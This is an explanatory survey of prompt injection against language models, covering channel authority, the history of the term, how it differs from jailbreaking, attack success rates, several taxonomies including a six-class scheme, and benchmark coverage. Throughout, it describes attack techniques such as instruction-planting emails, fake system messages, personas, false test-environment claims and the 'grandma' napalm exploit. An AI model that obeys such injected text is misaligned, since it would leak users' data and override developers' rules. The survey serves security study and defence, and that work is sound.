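# Prompt injection attacks on language models: types of technique, and how far they carry across conversation turns

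## What prompt injection is, and how it differs from jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as ChatGPT. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, overriding what the application's developer or user asked for. Simon Willison's weblog series *Prompt injection* gives the example of an assistant that can search and send a person's email. A stranger sends that person a message telling the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the stranger has stolen the figures without needing a password or access to the victim's computer.

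*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that sorts prompt injection attacks by how they work, lists exploits that vendors have confirmed in Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. It also lists a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023. Since late 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said that developers can contain the problem but can't, in practice, solve it. The difficulty starts with the form in which a chat model receives its input.

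### What a chat model receives

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. Many writers call both of these the system prompt, which sets out the model's job and the application's rules. User messages come from the person using the application. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies. Tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called, such as the text of a web page. Together, these messages make up the context. Software converts them into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model generates its next reply from the resulting sequence.

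A turn consists of one user message and the model's reply. A basic chat model stores nothing between turns, so the application resends the conversation each time. At the second turn, the model receives the system prompt, the first user message, the first reply and the second user message. By the twentieth turn, it reads nineteen earlier exchanges before the new message. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. When the model uses a tool, the application appends the tool's output to the conversation and runs the model again, perhaps many times within a single turn.

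So a sentence from turn one is still part of the input at turn twenty and can affect that reply. But when a conversation is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are still in the input.

People want most of this carry-over. Someone who asks for answers in French at the start expects French later on. When a model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. An attacker's sentence carries over through the same mechanism. Experiments have to establish how much influence it keeps, since a model can read a sentence and ignore it.

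### Channels and their authority

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memories and messages from other AI agents. Developers want the model to follow s and u and to treat d as material to work on. An injection places an attacker's text x in the context so that the model takes it for an instruction with high authority and replies in a way that breaks the rules in s or defeats what the user wanted. The injection is direct if x is in u and indirect if x is in a segment of d. The triple describes a single call to the model and leaves out the conversation so far, so anyone studying attacks over several turns has to add the earlier messages and replies.

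Developers want models to give some of these channels priority over others. The table shows the ordering that Damianakis and Psounis summarized from several vendors' documents. It is not an industry standard.

| Channel | Intended authority |
|---|---|
| The model maker's hard rules and safety training | Absolute |
| The provider's system prompt | Full |
| The application developer's prompt | High |
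| The user's message | Medium |
| The model's own earlier replies | Low or none, depending on the vendor |
| Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, other agents' messages, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user message | None |

When two instructions conflict, the one with more authority should win. OpenAI gave two examples when it explained its scheme in March 2026. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a fixed rule outranks the request. But a user who asks the model to insult them for fun can override the rule against abuse, because that rule is only a default. When two instructions at the same level of authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

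OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the model's own replies no authority, which matters for attacks that run over several turns. It also tells the model not to let its previous messages change how it interprets higher-level rules. If an attacker gets a model to agree at turn three that some rule does not apply, the model should disregard that agreement at turn four. These rules describe intended behavior, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

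The "no authority" rule also has exceptions. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the instructions file in the project folder, and that file reaches the model as tool output. OpenAI asks the model to use judgement, considering whether an instruction found in data bears on the task, how much damage it could do, and how much control the user has over its source. A flat ban on following instructions in documents would be simpler, but it would prevent many ordinary uses.

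Models learn to respect such an order of priority mostly through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper, set out the idea. It likens the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every command in kernel mode, with unrestricted privileges, and proposes that models learn to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Published training methods stopped at three or four levels of privilege until *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced one with five. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also encourages models to follow the hierarchy, because the conversations in it nearly always show a model obeying its system prompt.

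A language model has only a learned tendency to give some labels more weight than others, whereas an operating system looks up a permission and blocks a command that lacks it. An attacker can exploit that tendency, for example by making text from a low-priority channel pass for text from a high-priority one. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell call this failure role confusion in a 2026 paper that Willison discusses.

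### Where the term came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a conflicting instruction, and the model followed it. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain a trick, but the model still followed the instruction in the passage. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for this weakness. Someone on Twitter had used the phrase that May, but Willison's post made it popular.

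The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless programmer builds a database command by adding a visitor's input to a fixed string. A visitor who types database code where a name should go can then make the database run it. Developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by adding whatever the user typed to a fixed instruction. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as code. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

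Two months after prompt injection was named, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, systematically tested handwritten attacks on GPT-3. They separated goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model drop its assigned task for another, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it reveal its hidden instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 28.6%. Less powerful models resisted the attacks better, which the survey attributes to their being worse at following instructions. If that is right, the attack relies on the same ability that makes these models useful, and there is no particular reason to expect it to fade as models generally improve.

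In all of this work the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker could be someone else, because chatbots had begun to search the web and read documents, which brought strangers' writing into the context. They called this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Microsoft's browser let a user open Bing Chat beside a web page, and instructions on that page could steer the model even when the text was invisible to a human reader. An attacker could also send the text by email or leave it in a public code repository. Greshake and colleagues compared feeding such text to a model with running a stranger's program.

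A user who attacks an application directly is mostly a problem for its developer. In indirect injection, the attacker may never use the application, and the victim is often a user who only asked for a summary. Indirect injection can also happen by accident. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that began to answer in the character of a gerbil because its search step had retrieved software documentation containing a sample command with that instruction.

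One type of attack is hard to classify as direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a person copies text from an attacker's website, including instructions the attacker has slipped into it, and pastes it into ChatGPT. The attack resembles direct injection because the text arrives in the user's message, but it resembles indirect injection because a third party wrote the text. OpenAI's rules go by who wrote the text, so the model should try to work out where the pasted part begins and ends, and treat it as quoted material with no authority.

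### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attack on a model's safety training, meant to get content that the model's maker has trained it to refuse. The stock example is instructions for making napalm. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and in a March 2024 post Willison tried again to distinguish them. He wrote that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also treats the two as distinct and classes both as prompt hacking.

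Damianakis and Psounis word the distinction most carefully. They define a jailbreak by its goal, forbidden content, and its target, the model's safety training. They define an injection by its mechanism, in which attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. A single attack can therefore meet both definitions.

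It helps, with awkward cases, to imagine the application gone and only the bare model left. Is there still anything to attack?

A user who gets a company's chatbot to recite its confidential system prompt has carried out a prompt injection, not a jailbreak. The secret exists only within the application, and safety training doesn't teach models to withhold business instructions, so the user has broken only the developer's rule.

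The *Model Spec* has an example close to the second case, in which a developer tells a support bot for a shop called Acme not to bring up other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's products. Merely asking about a competitor is not an attack, but a customer who writes something that makes the model drop the developer's instructions and recommend the competitor has carried out an injection. Without those instructions, the model would have compared the two shops for anyone who asked.

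Damianakis and Psounis class the "grandma" role-play exploit as a jailbreak, not a prompt injection. A user with direct access to a model and no system prompt asks it to speak as a late grandmother who used to recite napalm recipes at bedtime. No application is involved, so the request contradicts no developer's instructions. It tries to get around the refusal that the model learned in training.

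If the same grandmother request works on a consumer chatbot whose system prompt also forbids advice on weapons, it overrides a developer's instruction as well as the safety training, so it counts as both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. This setting is realistic because many chat products, as Willison notes, put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and ChatGPT's image generator had a long list of them. Nobody can therefore tell which kind of attack a text is without knowing what safeguards it was used against. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly leave out collections of harmful requests aimed at bare models. They keep personas and other devices that began in jailbreaking when these appear in injections, and sort them with the rest into six classes by construction, meaning how the attacker's text is built, regardless of what it requests or how it reaches the model.

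Others use "prompt injection" more broadly. Greshake and colleagues included attacks that get around content restrictions. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out that two standard references, OWASP's 2025 list and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. An author at Learn Prompting, a teaching site, describes giving up an earlier understanding of the terms after a public exchange involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake. The broad usage is defensible because both attacks steer a model with crafted text, often the same text. However, it means that a reported success rate for "prompt injection" may mostly measure jailbreaks.

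Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking can lead someone to buy the wrong defence. Willison gives the example of a detector that a vendor has trained on known jailbreaks and sells as protection against injection. It may well catch the grandmother jailbreak but let through the email about the sales figures, because forwarding sales figures is a routine request and the only problem with this one is who made it.

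### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, that some judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker is looking for the text x that comes closest to

$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\big[\text{JUDGE}(R,O)=\text{True}\big]$$

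where 𝒯(C, x) is the context with x placed in it, R is the model's reply and O is the attacker's objective. The probability is there because a model's replies vary from run to run, so that the same text can fail once and work the next time. The judge answers only yes or no.

An attack's reported success rate can vary widely with how successes are counted. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests that a model should refuse, and a judge counts 60 of the 500 attempts as successes. The success rate per attempt is 12%. If those 60 successes fall on 30 different requests, a tester who counts a request as broken when any of its ten attempts works will report 60% from the same replies. A stricter judge who requires a complete and usable answer might reject 20 of the 60 successes, which would lower the rate per attempt to 8%. All three figures are valid, but comparing two papers'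 results is of little use without knowing which figure each paper reports.

The attacker's effort matters at least as much. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct texts submitted to two public attack competitions achieved their objective. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in a paper that Willison summarised, attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These rates are compatible because the 2% covers all the distinct texts people submitted, including failed experiments, while the 90% comes from adaptive attackers, who watch how a defence responds and keep changing the attack. Against Spotlighting, one of the 12 defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 28% of the time and an automated adaptive attack 99%. For several other defences, the success rate rose from 0% to 80% or more. A low success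 rate for fixed attacks is therefore very little evidence of how a defence would hold up against a persistent attacker.

### Which attacks researchers have studied

Jailbreaks have had far more attention from researchers than prompt injections. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. Jailbreaking came up in 712 of the papers and prompt injection in 192. Their injection category covers attacks through external data, so some direct injections were probably counted in other categories, and the true gap may be narrower. The gap is also closing, as attacks aimed at getting past safety training fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. None of the three main benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined allows a like-for-like comparison,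 because HarmBench tests only attacks on safety training, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test only indirect injection.

Research on multi-turn attacks also focuses heavily on jailbreaks, and there are reasons to doubt that its success rates apply to injection. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who sees every reply, can adapt the next message to it, and can back off when the model refuses. Someone who plants text in a web page typically gets only one passage into the context and may never learn how the model responded. A jailbreak also has to overcome the model's learned refusal to produce a particular kind of content, whereas an injection has to make the model follow a lower-ranked channel over a higher-ranked one, often for a request that no model would refuse from its own user. Findings about jailbreaks are most likely to carry over to multi-turn direct injection, where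 the attacker also holds one side of the conversation, but for indirect injection they can at best suggest hypotheses.

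## How published taxonomies sort the attacks

An email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address can fit several categories. An analyst would call it data theft when sorting by goal, and an indirect injection when sorting by delivery, because it arrives in the victim's inbox. It also counts as an automated attack if a program found the wording by trying thousands of variants. A researcher interested in causes would classify it by the weakness in the model's training that let it through. Someone sorting by construction would look at the text itself, in which the sender claims to be the finance director and wants the figures within the hour.

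All of these labels can be right at once, but one can't be inferred from another. For example, a count of data thefts doesn't show how many of the attacks involved posing as a manager. Damianakis and Psounis read 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes published between 2022 and September 2026, and found that most either sort attacks by something other than how they are constructed or mix several principles in one list.

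### Lists drawn from collected attacks

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 prompts from a website where people shared ways to jailbreak ChatGPT. Three of them sorted the prompts independently, met to settle their differences, and sorted them again. They found ten patterns and grouped them into three types by the intention behind the prompt. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question, as when the model plays a character who has to answer it. Attention shifting changes the task too, so that the model appears to be translating a passage or continuing a story. Privilege escalation is meant to remove the restrictions altogether, for example by telling the model that it is in a special mode.

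Of the 78 prompts, 76 used pretending, 14 used privilege escalation and 5 used attention shifting. The counts add up to more than 78 because a prompt can belong to several types.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) gives a longer list, of 29 techniques. The organisers of a public competition compiled it from the literature and from new techniques that contestants had submitted. Much of the work was sorting out names, because two research groups had used the similar terms "direct instruction attack" and "direct injection attack" for different things, while "payload splitting" and "token smuggling" had similar definitions. The organisers also broke attacks into components, so that a "special case attack" consists of a simple instruction plus a statement that it is special. The paper lists attackers' goals and delivery routes separately from the techniques, and it has no class for social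 engineering.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues refined earlier taxonomies with new data in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025). They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, a small Italian language model, and labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand. They sorted the attacks by mechanism into seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They chose mechanism because many safety filters work from lists of harmful content, and the early messages of an attack over several turns may contain nothing harmful. A label that describes how the attacker is steering the model can apply from the first message.

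### Standards and mixed schemes

Standards bodies have mostly used other criteria. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's objective, such as compromising privacy, and by the capability the attacker needs, such as control over a document the model will read. It includes role-play as one technique within that arrangement. OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection sorts attacks by delivery, by how they spread and by encoding. MITRE ATLAS sorts them by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an operation, and by technique. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OWASP has no separate category for social engineering, scenario framing or dictating the form of the reply. Neither OWASP nor NIST has a separate category for text that imitates a trusted source, although MITRE ATLAS does.

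This isn't necessarily a fault, because a company deciding which systems to protect first needs to know what an attacker could steal and by what route, and doesn't need a theory of role-play.

Taxonomies that mix sorting principles cause more trouble, because their categories overlap. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreaks into seven types by dominant mechanism. One type covers attacks that another language model writes, another covers attacks that a program produces by altering complete prompts, a third covers attacks that run over several turns, and a fourth covers strategies that people devise, such as personas. A persona could therefore appear under any of these four types, depending on who or what wrote it and how many messages it took. The scheme suits the paper's main purpose, which is to compare attackers'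 methods and costs, but it can't show whether personas work.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt sorted jailbreaks in yet another way, by two failures of safety training that might explain their success.

### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis published their taxonomy, PIAtlas, in October 2026. It sorts attacks only by how they are constructed. They begin by holding the attacker's request fixed, and then ask which other parts of the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. For example, the request might be an instruction in an email to forward the sales figures, and the attacker could change the rest of the email.

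This taxonomy divides a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text. An attacker who changes one of those parts may change the corresponding decision without changing the request. The taxonomy therefore has six classes of attack, one for each part.

| What the model does | What this depends on | Class | How an attacker might use it |
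|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | Its legibility | Obfuscation | Writes the order in code, in fragments or in another language |
| Attributes the text to a source | Its apparent source | Structural spoofing | Formats the order like a system message or a tool's output |
| Recognises an instruction and ranks it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | Gives a bare order, claims to cancel earlier orders, or adds a step to the user's task |
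| Weighs the reasons for complying | The reason offered | Social engineering | Claims to be the finance director, or says that the matter is urgent |
| Judges the request within its situation | The world or role | Scenario framing | Tells the assistant that it is in a story, a game or a simulation, or that it is someone else |
| Chooses the form of its reply | The form demanded | Output coercion | Dictates the opening words or forbids a refusal |

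Damianakis and Psounis present the six decisions as a simplified description of a model's behaviour, not its architecture. OpenAI's Model Spec gives models guidance on all of them except the one about legibility. For example, it ranks instructions by channel and prohibits models from letting arguments or role-play override a higher-level rule.

The six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Scenario framing has four techniques: persona, simulation, fiction and hypotheticals, and games or challenges. Social engineering has seven, including urgency and threats, claims of authority, and commitment, in which the attacker builds on something the model has already agreed to.

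The taxonomy deliberately leaves out an attack's goal, delivery and search method. It counts turn structure as part of delivery, so annotators label a multi-turn attack one turn at a time. They label a gradually escalating attack, for example, as a series of turns that use commitment. A one-message attack and a twenty-message attack can therefore receive the same class labels, so anyone studying conversations has to record separately how the attack unfolded.

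### Where one class ends and another begins

An annotator labels stretches of text within an attack, each the shortest that changes one of the six parts compared with a plain command making the same request. Most attacks contain several such stretches and so get several labels. For example, an email that assigns the model a persona inside a fake system message gets both scenario framing and structural spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can combine several elements.

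Annotators first decode any disguised text, because they can't apply the other tests until they know what it says. They then check for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering, and leave instruction manipulation until last. Every injection gives some instruction, so text that passes no other test still gets that label. The label therefore applies to nearly every injection and isn't very informative.

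Short rules settle the recurring cases. A claim of authority is social engineering when made in ordinary prose and structural spoofing when made through tags or formatting. Making up an earlier statement by the assistant is also structural spoofing, but dictating what it says next is output coercion. Arguing the model out of a refusal is social engineering, while forbidding a refusal is output coercion. Text that a web page hides from human readers counts as delivery if the model receives it as ordinary words, but invisible characters that reach the model's input count as obfuscation.

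Two rules matter most for a study of framing. A persona the attacker gives to the model is scenario framing, while a role the attacker claims is social engineering. A real-world purpose, such as research, is social engineering, while a purpose inside a fictional world is scenario framing. Other researchers draw these lines differently, as the table shows. A dash means the scheme has no pattern for the device.

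| Device | Liu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model | Pretending | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Scenario framing |
| Claimed research purpose | Pretending | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Social engineering |
| Claim that the model is in a special mode | Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation | Scenario framing |
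| Order in capital letters | – | Privilege escalation | Instruction manipulation |
| Order repeated several times | – | Persuasion | Instruction manipulation |
| Request split into fragments | – | Cognitive overload | Obfuscation |

One paper's figure for "role-play and fictional scenarios" may include prompts that merely say the user is doing research, while another's figure for "scenario framing" may exclude them. Readers can't compare the two figures without checking how each paper classified such prompts.

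### Why six?

Damianakis and Psounis describe the number six as a heuristic approximation, neither proven nor final, but give three reasons for it. First, when the request is held fixed, every attack they know of changes either one of the six parts or something they have set aside, such as delivery. Second, each part can change while the other five stay the same, so no class is redundant. Third, six is a useful level of detail, because finer divisions only describe how an attacker changes a part, and coarser ones merge parts that attackers change separately. They concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, but the merged class would not distinguish a reason to comply from a changed situation.

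They also say they would add a class if an attack worked through a part that none of the six classes covers, recurred in at least three independent sources, and called for a different kind of defence. They would merge two classes if models turned out to read both parts in a single decision, which has to be tested on models because sorting attack texts can't show it.

To test for gaps, Damianakis and Psounis tried to fit all 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes into their six classes. They assigned 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a delivery route, so none needed a seventh class. This is decent evidence that they haven't overlooked anything their predecessors noticed. But the test was lenient, because the same two people designed the classes and decided what fell outside them. They also derived the classes partly from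 documented attacks, along with facts about how models learn and imitate human text, so a good fit with published attacks is partly expected. In a stricter test, outsiders would classify newly discovered attacks.

### How reliable the labels are

The corpus behind PIAtlas merges 20 public datasets. Removing exact duplicates reduced it from 868,374 records to 444,498 distinct attack instructions, about 94% of which came from public games and competitions. Damianakis and Psounis labelled only 8,663 records, made up of 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition described below.

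Claude Opus 5.5 did the labelling, quoting the words that justified each label. The first author then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers or the source of each text. Damianakis and Psounis measured agreement with a score called micro-F1, which pools the labels from all the records:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of labels that the model and the human both gave, *FP* the number that only the model gave, and *FN* the number that only the human gave. Perfect agreement scores 1. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

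Those figures make the technique labels look somewhat more reliable than they are. The model and the human assigned exactly the same set of classes to 87% of the records, but the same set of techniques to only 56%. Class frequencies are therefore fairly safe to use, but claims about a single technique need more care. The human was also one of the two people who wrote the rules, so high agreement shows that the model applied them as intended, but not whether someone else would read them the same way.

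### Benchmarks compared with attackers who adapt

In LLMail-Inject, contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant that had working defences, including classifiers that looked for injections. The contestants adapted their attacks to these defences, whereas a benchmark usually uses a fixed set of attacks written in advance.

| Class | Share of benchmark templates | Share of LLMail-Inject templates |
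|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

The contestants also combined more classes. About 77% of the benchmark templates used one or two classes, while about 77% of the LLMail-Inject templates used three or more.

Using the 300 human-labelled records to correct for labelling errors narrows some of the gaps but reverses none. Obfuscation is still 59 percentage points more common in LLMail-Inject, structural spoofing 42 points and social engineering 32 points. The simplest explanation is that people who face a filter put effort into disguising their text and its source. A benchmark with little obfuscation would then be a poor test of how well a defence works against such people.

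But it is only one competition, and the contestants differed from the benchmark authors in more than their ability to adapt. They were all trying to make an email assistant send a message. The sample also leaves out the contest's second phase and over-represents emails that triggered the assistant's sending function.

The fall in scenario framing from 14% to 4% is the weakest part of the comparison, because nearly all of the framing in the benchmarks comes from BrowseSafe, a collection of attacks on AI web browsers. BrowseSafe supplied 1,079 of the 4,663 templates, and 51% of its templates use a frame, which is roughly 550 of the 634 framed templates in the whole set. Without BrowseSafe, the share across the other benchmarks would be between 2% and 3%, slightly below the figure for LLMail-Inject. The fall therefore reflects one benchmark's heavy use of framing and isn't evidence that attackers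 drop framing when they face a live defence.

The use of scenario framing varies even more with the kind of attack than with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 97% of their jailbreak prompts. Their category is broader than scenario framing because it includes claims of research, but that can hardly explain the whole difference between jailbreaks and injections. People who want a chatbot to produce forbidden content have relied heavily on characters and stories, which appear only sparingly in most collections of injections.

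Injections that use framing seldom use it alone. Of those 634 benchmark templates, 482 also use social engineering. An experiment that tested framing alone would isolate its effect, but few of these collections contain such an attack.

### Why a common technique need not be a dangerous one

A class can be common because a dataset's author generated many examples of it. Agent Security Bench supplied 2,000 of the benchmark templates by combining 400 tool names with five ways of wrapping the attacker's instruction. Two of the five use structural spoofing, and the resulting 800 templates make up almost half of the structural spoofing in the benchmarks. In competitions, the frequencies reflect what people tried, so the 76% figure for structural spoofing is mainly a record of contestants' guesses about what would work. Most of what they tried failed, and 1.4% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject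 achieved their objective.

Liu and colleagues found that privilege escalation was much rarer than pretending in their collection, but that privilege-escalation prompts which combined several techniques were more likely to succeed. They tested the ChatGPT models of early 2023, so the techniques may rank differently on newer models.

Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. All 13 used instruction manipulation, and five used structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two, and obfuscation in one. Both scenario framing attacks falsely told the model it was in a safe or test environment, without using a character or story. In many of the 13, the clever part was how the attacker delivered the text, such as by placing it where a human reviewer would not see it. A plainly worded order can do a lot of damage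 if it reaches an assistant that can read private files and send data out.

Thirteen incidents are too few to rank the classes by danger, and they over-represent systems connected to tools. A proper ranking would need each class's success rate, rather than its frequency, measured against the same models with the same requests and the same judge.

### Which categories go untested

Iyer and colleagues audited the benchmarks in May 2026 with their own grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns sort attacks by the defence they get around. These columns don't match the PIAtlas classes. Role-play, hypothetical framing and social engineering largely share a column for persuasion and deception, and indirect injection, which PIAtlas treats as a delivery method, has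 its own column.

The three main benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, all in the row for safety training, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two, indirect injection for hijacking and for extracting information. Three further benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, cover no additional cells. No benchmark in the audit covers attacks on a model's internals or attacks on service, such as making a model generate so much text that it becomes slow or expensive to run.

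None of the six benchmarks tests whether persuasion or a false scenario in a user's own message can make an application misuse its tools or reveal a secret. These gaps, in the rows for hijacking and extracting information, matter most for framing.

The audit probably overstates this gap, because it looked at only six benchmarks. CyberSecEval, as labelled by Damianakis and Psounis, has attacks of all six PIAtlas classes, including claims of authority and imaginary worlds used to extract private information. It would fill some of the empty cells, although it contributes only 154 templates. The grid also depends on how its makers classified each attack. They placed no published attack in the cell for extracting information by indirect injection, even though InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test that. When a second language model reclassified 200 attacks, it put 94.5% of them in the same row but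 only 80.5% in the same cell.

Iyer and colleagues considered weighting each cell by the number of attack types in it, which would raise coverage from 25% to about 80%. They rejected this measure because it rewards benchmarks for testing what researchers already study most. Together, the two figures show that benchmarks follow the literature closely and leave most of the grid untested.

Researchers often test defences for AI agents on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn, but according to the PIAtlas labels, none of these contains a template with scenario framing. A defence could score perfectly on all four without being tested against a persona, a story or a false claim about its environment. HarmBench includes handwritten jailbreaks and persuasive prompts, but it uses them to get past safety training rather than as injections. Among the benchmarks that Damianakis and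 Psounis labelled, only BrowseSafe tests framing as an injection with more than about 40 templates.

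## Framing, narrative and role manipulation

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to explain how a pin tumbler lock works. They could simply ask. They could also add one of four things, which people tend to lump together as "role-play" or "framing":

- A persona for the model: they tell it to answer as a retired locksmith.
- A claimed role: they say that they are a locksmith themselves.
- A fictional or hypothetical setting: they place the question in a story, or in an imagined town where everyone has lost their keys.
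- A real-world purpose: they say the answer is for a lesson they are preparing. If they made the purpose up, it is a pretext.

Personas and fictional settings change the situation in which the model evaluates a request, while claimed roles and purposes give it a reason to comply without changing the situation. Damianakis and Psounis use this difference to separate scenario framing from social engineering.

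Asking whether the added words could be a lie usually helps to classify them. "I am a locksmith" could be false, and someone with the right records could check it, whereas "You are a retired locksmith" is open make-believe. The exception is a false claim about the model's own surroundings, such as that it is running in a test environment. This could be a lie, but Damianakis and Psounis count it as scenario framing because it misdescribes the situation in which the model is acting.

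Damianakis and Psounis suggest different defences against scenario framing and social engineering. They suggest countering scenario framing with limits on personas and training that makes a model behave the same inside a frame as outside it. They suggest countering social engineering by training models to resist persuasion and by checking authority somewhere other than the prompt. For example, a company can check its staff directory when someone claims to be its finance director, but this check doesn't help when a message tells the assistant that it is in a play.

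### Four hard cases

A novelist asks for a scene in which a locksmith teaches an apprentice how a lock works. The message seems to contain a claimed role (novelist), a purpose (the book) and a fictional setting (the workshop). The scene is a frame only if the person wants the facts about locks and will throw the dialogue away. The wording can be identical when the person wants the scene itself, in which case the scene is the request.

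A benchmark annotator knows what the attacker wanted because the benchmark records it, but a model reading a live message has to guess. The model can judge its own planned reply more reliably, by considering how much usable instruction would remain if the characters were removed. This hardly matters for instructions on picking a lock, but a dangerous procedure would still work if someone copied it out of a character's dialogue.

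A person might claim to be a safety researcher and ask a shop's support bot to list the greetings it uses. The claimed job and research are both reasons to comply, but they don't change the bot's role. If the person adds that the bot is running in a sandbox where the shop's rules don't apply, the message also changes the bot's claimed situation. An annotator should label the two claims separately, even though they often occur together because real safety researchers use sandboxes.

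Games are harder to classify because one message can combine several techniques. A user might propose a quiz in which the model must answer in rhyme, then ask for the capital of France. The quiz is scenario framing because it replaces the usual rules with its own. The demand for rhyme is also output coercion, as a rule against skipping questions would be. If the user promises the model a real tip for winning, the message also contains social engineering, because the tip is an incentive. Giarrusso and colleagues would put the quiz under "benign context framing", together with claims of academic research, because both make a request look less risky.

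The last case is a web page with a line formatted to look like a system message, telling an assistant to talk like a pirate. Under the labelling rules, this counts as both a persona and structural spoofing. To find out which part makes the attack succeed, an experimenter needs four versions of the text: one with both parts, one with the persona in ordinary prose, one with the false label around a different order, and one with neither part. The result would affect the choice of defence, since better separation of channels could deal with the false label but leave the persona untouched.

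Few published attacks can be separated into individual techniques this easily. Most people would call the "grandma" exploit role-play, but *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an example of emotional appeal. It could have both labels under the PIAtlas rules, and a success rate for the whole prompt can't show which of the two techniques made the difference.

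### Persuasion without a story

Zeng and colleagues wanted to study persuasion separately from imaginary scenes and assigned roles. They drew 40 techniques, grouped into 13 strategies, from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They call 31 of these ethical, including citing evidence, quoting an expert and appealing to shared values. The other nine include threats, false promises and misrepresentation. Their example of misrepresentation is a user who claims to be a forensic scientist with an academic purpose, which combines a claimed role with a pretext.

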